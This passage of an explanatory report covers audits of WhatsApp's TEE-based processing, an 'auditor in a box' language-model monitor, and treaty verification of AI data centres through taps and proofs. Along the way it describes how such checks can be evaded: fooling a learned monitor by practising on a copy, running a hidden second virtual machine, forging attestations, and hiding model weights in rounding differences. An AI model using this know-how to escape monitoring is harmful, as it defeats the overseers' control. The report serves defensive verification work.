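In the same article, Trail of Bits says that Meta patched the vulnerabilities that had compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the firm's full report lists 16 issues as resolved, four as partly resolved and eight, all of low or informational severity, as unresolved. Two of the partly resolved issues are of high severity. One is the lack of a reproducible build, so unaffiliated reviewers still can't get full assurance from reading the source code. Meta has improved its internal controls over builds and says it is working on the rest. The audit describes an older system, because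 Meta has since revised its design. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) reached its third version in October 2026.

NCC Group (2025) audited the same service separately, mainly by reading source code. CyberInsider reports that this audit took 115 person-days, and heise online's *Writing Help* reports 21 findings, which brings the total for the two audits to 49. Assuming a five-day week, the two audits took about 175 person-days. Few customers of AI companies could pay for that much work, and none could repeat it for every release.

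### Would a smaller base have prevented the findings?

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists all 28 of its findings, so readers can estimate how many a smaller trusted base would have prevented. Only one is plainly about something unnecessary, a set of channels between the virtual machine and its host.

A generous count adds seven more findings. Two are the unmeasured inputs, which a simpler virtual machine might not have accepted, and a third concerns how the virtual machine copied files from the host. The other four are a file format for models that can carry executable code, an outdated encryption protocol that the app still permitted, old libraries whose notable flaws were in functions the service didn't use, and a text-processing step that the auditors suggested moving to the phone. The total is then eight of the 28 findings (29%), including two of the eight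 high-severity ones. Another reader might reasonably classify several of these differently.

Most of the remaining 20 findings concern missing or inadequate checks, or information leaks through signals such as the length of a reply. Removing code would not have helped with the missing checks, and Meta fixed several of them by adding code, which made the trusted base larger but more secure. The app now compares the firmware's patch level with a certificate from AMD, the virtual machine runs NVIDIA's attestation tool before it starts work, and a new bootloader checks the hardware tables.

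The 29% figure does leave out one benefit of a smaller base. The virtual machine contained a customised Linux system assembled from public packages and Meta's own compiled programs. With fewer components, Meta would have found it easier to make the build reproducible, and the auditors could have spent longer on each one. Hess and colleagues recommended removing kernel drivers that the virtual machine didn't need, such as one for a type of hardware switch that it probably never used.

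### An auditor in a box

An auditor who knows exactly which code is running can also have that code do some of the auditing. A 2026 design called an "auditor in a box" runs an open-weight language model inside a TEE, where it examines one party's private data on behalf of another. Both parties first sign a plan that lists the inputs, each prompt and piece of code, and the outputs that may leave the TEE. Attestation assures them that the TEE will run only that plan.

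A customer might want an AI company to check her conversations for signs of weapons development but not for her political views. An ordinary monitor could check for either, and she has no way to find out which. In the proposed system, the company stores her conversations encrypted with a key that only the box holds. The box rejects any question outside the signed plan and releases only the agreed answers. An outside auditor could use the same system to check on the company regularly, for example by getting a yes-or-no answer every week on whether it has trained a model on certain personal data.

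The box's language model is in the trusted base for some claims but not others. An ordinary program can limit each run to one bit of output, so a weekly check can't reveal more than 52 bits a year, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. But the claim that the answers are correct depends on the model's judgement, which has all the difficulties of learned monitors. The monitored party can also practise on its own copy of the model until it finds an input that fools it. To counter this, the design chooses at random between several models and lets each party add a private filter against manipulation. This makes an attack harder, but choosing between models won't help much if they make the same mistakes.

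When the box wrongly flags something, the monitored party can appeal by submitting more evidence, which the box also evaluates. This assumes that an innocent party will usually have some evidence to offer. That seems reasonable when the flag comes from a misunderstood project name, but less so when the suspicion is general, because the party may be innocent simply because nothing happened.

A working prototype runs in one of Tinfoil's confidential virtual machines, but it is a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as either party and read both sides' data, and no real adversary has tested it. The virtual machine proves only that the agreed check ran, not that the company isn't processing other data somewhere else. To detect that, the design relies on human auditors with broad access who return from time to time.

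### Closed chips and the keys inside them

Every check in this chain depends on trusting the processor's manufacturer. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs to govern AI. A commercial processor's design and much of its firmware are secret. Even if the design were published, an auditor would have trouble confirming that the factory followed it. A government could send inspectors into the factory, but everyone else would then have to trust the inspectors.

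OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square work on open designs for security chips, and some open designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. But these chips handle start-up and cryptographic keys, and nobody offers an open equivalent of the large processors that run AI models.

The keys are even harder to verify. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA either create the secret keys in their chips or certify them. Anyone who controls that process can forge an attestation for any software without owning the chip that supposedly signed it, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with it. Apple's use of two independent vendors helps, because both would have to cooperate or have their keys stolen. It helps less if both are based in the same country and auditors suspect that country's government.

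An attacker with physical access may not need the manufacturer's help to forge attestations. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.Fail, an attack that uses inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to recover secret keys, including keys that sign attestations. It affected recent Intel and AMD processors and also undermined NVIDIA's attestations. Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared about a month earlier and targeted servers with older memory. Intel and AMD replied that they did not design these products to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

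That is a fair reply to a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and mainly worries about hackers, but it is of little use to an auditor who suspects the server's owner. Unmitigated Risk observes that attestation works best when the person relying on it also owns the hardware, as with a security key on a keyring. In an audit of an AI company, the company usually owns or controls the hardware, and the person relying on the attestation may never have visited the building where it is kept.

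One compromised chip can also endanger a whole service. If the verifier accepts every genuine AMD processor, an attacker can take as long as they need to extract the key from a single one, then use it to impersonate any server. This is why Hess and colleagues rated the finding that WhatsApp accepted processors that weren't Meta's as high severity. Meta now publishes a fingerprint of each approved processor's certificate, and Apple's hardware ledger serves a similar purpose. Such lists limit which chips are useful to an attacker, but they don't show that the listed chips are free of tampering.

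Hess and colleagues therefore also recommended physical protection, with locked enclosures, numbered seals and switches that cut the power if somebody opens the case. Attestation still depends on physical security similar to the Air Force's guards and locked rooms.

### The second virtual machine

Even if the chips are sound, the keys are safe and every attestation is genuine, an auditor knows only about the virtual machines that reported to her. The same computer can run a second confidential virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring. The first cannot detect it, because TEEs are designed to hide their contents from everything else on the machine. Gloria Z calls this "the gaping hole" in plans to verify whole data centres by attestation.

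She estimates how much it could matter for a data centre with 10,000 graphics processors that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator diverts 1% of the capacity, the hidden share performs

0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second.

At that rate, it would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. This assumes the processors run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, which is more typical of a large training run, it would take about 290 days.

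By the same arithmetic, an auditor would have to account for about 99.7% of the data centre's capacity to be sure that the rest, even at full speed, would take at least a year to reach the threshold. Attestations can't show that she has done so, because they don't reveal how much of each chip's time went unreported. Gloria Z suggests comparing the company's declarations with measurements an auditor can take from outside the chip, such as power consumption and network traffic.

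The company in the running example has the same problem on a smaller scale. It could give the customer's auditor a perfect attestation for the sandbox, the proxy and the log collector while a second copy of the agent worked on the same code from another machine without a proxy.

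## Can rivals audit each other without shared trusted hardware?

Suppose two rival states agree to limit how they develop AI, and each wants to check what the other computes. The inspected state, called the prover, owns the data centre. The inspecting state, called the verifier, wants evidence that the prover ran only the computations it declared. Each state would play both roles, and neither would rely on chips that the other could have altered.

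Trusted execution environments (TEEs) don't solve the problem of auditing a rival, because they fail if the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer collude, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes. Two firms that buy processors from the same outside manufacturer may accept that risk, but a state has to assume that a rival government can enlist its own chip industry.

Inspecting the chips doesn't solve the problem either. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and that nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. A state could destroy a sample of chips, but nobody knows how to prove that the remaining chips are identical to the sample. If one altered chip among 10,000 is enough to defeat the system, a random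 sample of 100 has only a 1% chance of including it.

### Software independence

Designers of voting machines faced a similar problem, because the software had become too complex for anyone to be sure it counted votes correctly. In *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed a solution they call software independence, which means that an unnoticed change or error in a voting system's software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

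A touch-screen machine that stores votes only electronically fails this test. If a bug switches votes as the machine records them, every recount of those records will repeat the error. If the machine also prints a paper record, which the voter checks before leaving, a count of the paper can expose the bug. Rivest and Wack call the system strongly software-independent if officials can also use the paper to correct the result, and weakly so if they would have to hold the election again.

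Software independence removes the voting software from the trusted computing base for the claim that the outcome is correct. The base then consists of the paper ballots, their storage and the people who count them. This works only if voters check their ballots and someone counts them.

For AI, the prover's data centre takes the place of the voting machine. The verifier needs a record that the prover cannot change afterwards, and a way to recount that doesn't depend on the prover's chips.

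### From network tap to released result

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, proposes such a system. Cankaya advises against trying to build a processor that two rival states would both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have attempted this for three decades and, by his account, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His system works like this:

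1. The prover's AI machines sit in a sealed area whose only way out is a monitored network link. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, hashes the traffic in small groups without interpreting it.
2. The hashes go to both states. The prover keeps the traffic itself and labels it in a list called a manifest, for example as the answer to a particular request.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to a guarded room in the prover's data centre.
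4. The prover supplies the traffic behind those hashes and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
5. At least three computer clusters in the room each check the traffic against the hashes, repeat the computation and check whether it was allowed. The prover trusts one cluster, the verifier another and a third party the last.
6. If the clusters agree, a result in a pre-agreed format leaves the room. It might list only the hashes that passed. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two states investigate.

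The order matters because the hashes commit the prover to its traffic before it knows which parts the verifier will choose. If the prover can't produce traffic that matches a chosen hash, it fails the check. If the traffic matches but the repeated computation gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault.

The tap also helps with the second virtual machine that attestation cannot reveal. That machine could still run, but its results would have to leave through the tapped link, and the prover would later have to explain them. Repeating the work is necessary because simpler measurements reveal too little. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared computation ran.

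### Who relies on which device

The tap belongs to the verifier, but it sits in the prover's data centre and handles the prover's secrets, so the prover needs to know that only hashes leave it. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the prover a copy of the tap's output, and the prover recomputes every hash to check the output.

A hostile tap could still hide a message in the timing of its signals. To prevent this, the prover's gateway receives the hashes and sends them on at a different pace. A second splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output so the verifier can check that the gateway hasn't changed the hashes.

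The data centre's ordinary traffic could carry hidden messages too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that overwrites the parts of each packet where the prover could hide data. Some of those parts must contain random numbers to keep the connection secure, and whoever chose the numbers could hide a message in them. Each state's device therefore commits to a random number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one state chose its number honestly.

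Repeating an AI computation inside the guarded room takes fast processors that nobody can fully check. Cankaya divides each cluster into an executor, which has the fast processors, and an instructor, a minimal device that its owner can secure. The instructor gives the executor the inputs but withholds the output that the prover claims, then compares that output with the executor's result. A compromised executor therefore can't just copy the claimed output, unless the inputs, which also come from the prover, reveal it.

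| Part | Job | Who relies on it | Check by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Hashes the traffic | Verifier | The prover recomputes every hash |
| Gateway for hashes and results | Removes hidden signals | Prover | The verifier compares its input and output |
| Verifier's instructor | Compares claimed and repeated outputs | Verifier | The prover sees everything that leaves the room |
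| Prover's instructor | Makes the same comparison and blocks any other disclosure | Prover | The verifier's instructor reaches its own verdict |
| Executors | Repeat the computation | Nobody, if the comparison works | The instructor withholds the expected answer |
| Splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Control where information can go | Both | Joint inspection |

As an example of how small an instructor could be, Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research prototype in which a small device checks a processor's work before any output leaves the computer. The device's design takes 3,543 lines, which an auditor could read in about 24 hours at 150 lines an hour. An instructor also wouldn't have to be fast. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) makes the same point about a server that checks a model's answers: the server's code doesn't need to be highly optimised,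 so it can stay simple.

The trusted base for the rest of the room is harder to shrink. Someone has to supply software that reassembles the network traffic into files and decides whether a computation broke the rules. Cankaya accepts that this part needs a larger trusted base. If the treaty forbids certain uses of AI, such as fraud, a language model may make that decision. The model is then part of the trusted base for the verdict and can make any mistake a learned monitor can make.

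The two states don't have to share a trusted chip, because the splitter they both rely on contains no digital logic. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Under the failure test, both states also have to trust the building's cabling, walls and guards, and the sensors that look for radio signals or messages in the power supply.

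Rivest and Wack would probably object to the guarded room. A draft voting standard would have let voters confirm their choices on two electronic systems from different vendors instead of on paper. Rivest and Wack recommended dropping this option because both records still depended on software and officials would struggle to enforce a rule requiring separate vendors.

The objection is weaker here because the verifier builds its own cluster and has strong reason to make it different from the prover's, while a voter must trust both vendors. But if the clusters share a software library or a type of processor, one flaw could make them all produce the same wrong result. The system is also at best weakly software-independent, because detecting a forbidden training run doesn't undo it.

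### How many checks are enough?

If a fraction p of the recorded computations break the rules, n random checks have a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding at least one violation, the same formula as for testing a learned monitor.

| Computations checked | Chance of detection if 1% break the rules | If 0.1% do | If one in a million does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 0.1% |
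| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 1% |

The total number of computations doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks are as informative about a huge data centre as about a small one. But the same violation rate means far more violations in the huge one. In Cankaya's example, a group of data centres with 200,000 processors answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% is about 17 million requests a day.

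A state that wanted help with a weapon might need only 17,000 requests, or one in a million of those made in a day. An audit of 3,000 of that day's requests would almost certainly miss them. If the state made 17,000 forbidden requests every day for a year, the daily audits would total about 1.1 million checks and have a 67% chance of finding at least one. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting a large training run than rare misuse.

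The calculation also assumes that the prover can't predict the sample, that every violation passes through a tap, and that checks never miss a violation. If each check recognises only half of the violations it examines, the verifier needs about 6,000 checks instead of 3,000 for the same 95% chance. No number of checks will reveal work in a data centre that the prover never declared. Harack and colleagues suggest using satellite images, intelligence work and data on electricity use to look for undeclared data centres.

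False alarms are another problem. Suppose one check in 1,000 fails because of a technical fault. An honest prover would then have about three failures in 3,000 checks, as many as a prover with perfect equipment that cheats on 0.1% of requests. Cankaya wants the states to measure the normal failure rate in advance and agree on how to investigate failures. Otherwise a cheater could blame its equipment, or a technical fault could end the agreement.

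### Repeating a computation exactly

AI processors round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Even if the prover is honest, rerunning the same computation may therefore produce slightly different text. If the verifier tolerates such differences, the prover can hide data in them.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of a word. With 200,000 processors each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the prover could smuggle out

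0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leave the data centre in a little over two days. This is a worst case, in which every processor is fully busy and the prover controls every answer. By comparison, the prover could hide only about 1,000 bits a day in fake hardware failures.

The remedy is to make repetitions exact. Cankaya argues that this only requires the prover to record the type of processor, the model's weights, the software versions, how it divided the work between processors, and how many requests it processed together. Of these, only the last changes while a model is answering requests. He has reproduced the rounding of one small model, Qwen3 4B, in software that doesn't need the original type of processor, but he hasn't yet tried to make the software fast.

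### Where to put the boundary

Cankaya leaves the size of the sealed area to negotiation. Harack and colleagues compare several possibilities.

| Enclosure | How the states inspect it | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chip | Joint production, since inspection afterwards destroys it | Rules can apply to each processor | Manufacturers would have to reveal trade secrets |
| Pod of dozens to hundreds of chips | Joint inspection, then a gateway that records its traffic | Matches the unit that trains or runs a model | An inspector may have to attend every repair |
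| Data centre in a shipping container | Joint inspection before it leaves, then remote sensors | A military can keep its location secret | Sensor data could reveal the location, and repairs may require a return trip |
| Whole data centre | Intensive inspection at first, then occasional visits, cameras and sensors | Covers everything that enters or leaves | It is hard to show that no hidden transmitter exists |

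Another proposal is a jointly run facility where both states inspect equipment at the same time. If they took turns, whichever state tested a device last, in private, could alter it. Taps and gateways are easier to inspect than AI chips. They don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the states could build them together in an older factory or use chips simple enough to examine afterwards, though the devices would be somewhat slower.

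Harack and colleagues, in the Oxford report, and Cankaya, in the MIRI draft, disagree about where to repeat the computations. Harack and colleagues would send encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both states build and guard. Cankaya prefers a room on the prover's own site, so that secrets never leave, even in encrypted form. But every site would then need a room secure enough to keep even a few bits from leaking to the verifier, whereas a neutral centre would be the only place to guard. However, one break-in there could expose the secrets of many sites.

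### Proofs instead of a guarded room

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* lists three ways to repeat a computation without trusting the other side's hardware. The prover can repeat it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can repeat it inside one that the prover controls, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that it knows secret data w for which C(x, w) = y, without revealing w. C is the agreed computation, x is the public input and y is the public output. The secret data can include the model's weights and the user's request. The verifier checks the proof on its own computers at its own site, so nobody has to build or guard a secure room.

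Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation are slow to produce. Cankaya cites 2024 figures in which a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 processor to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. The same processor can run the computation in under a second, so the proof takes roughly a thousand times as long or more. Specialised hardware might make proving 10 to 100 times faster.

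Proving only a sample of requests makes even the 2024 proving time manageable. At 803 seconds per proof, 100 processors can produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If all of them are valid, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. Those 100 processors are 0.05% of Cankaya's 200,000. For a model 100 times as large, he estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 processors, assuming that proving time keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did for smaller models.

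The proofs work with whole numbers, while AI processors use rounded decimals, so the proved output may not match the recorded traffic exactly. Reproducing the rounding inside a proof is still an open problem, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and the prover can hide data in them.

Zero-knowledge proofs also leave some code in the verifier's trusted base. By the failure test, this includes the program that checks the proofs and the software that translates the model into the equations the proofs use. If the translation omits an equation, a valid proof may establish the wrong statement, as can happen in Lean when the specification is wrong. Some types of proof also need a one-time setup, and anyone who keeps its secret values could forge proofs. Other types avoid the setup but produce longer proofs.

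The tap and the sealed area also stay in the trusted computing base, because a proof that the declared work ran doesn't show that no other work ran.

### What exists so far

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Splitters and network taps | In commercial use, for example at the Frankfurt stock exchange |
| Removal of hidden messages from packets | Research prototype on a programmable network switch |
| Gateway that neither state has to trust | Software simulation |
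| Exact repetition on other hardware | Proof of concept for one small model |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for language models | Research prototypes, tested up to 13 billion parameters |
| Guarded room with three clusters | Design only |
| Neutral data centre and container | Design only |

The simulated gateway handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Cankaya and colleagues expect dedicated hardware to close the gap, since others have already built packet-cleaning devices that run at full speed. They think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

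Harack and colleagues estimate that states could verify compliance with rules about data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Nobody has yet assembled the whole system or let a hostile team attack it, and some basic engineering questions remain open. For example, Cankaya doesn't know how to supply the guarded room with electricity securely, and power lines are among the most likely routes for a hidden signal.
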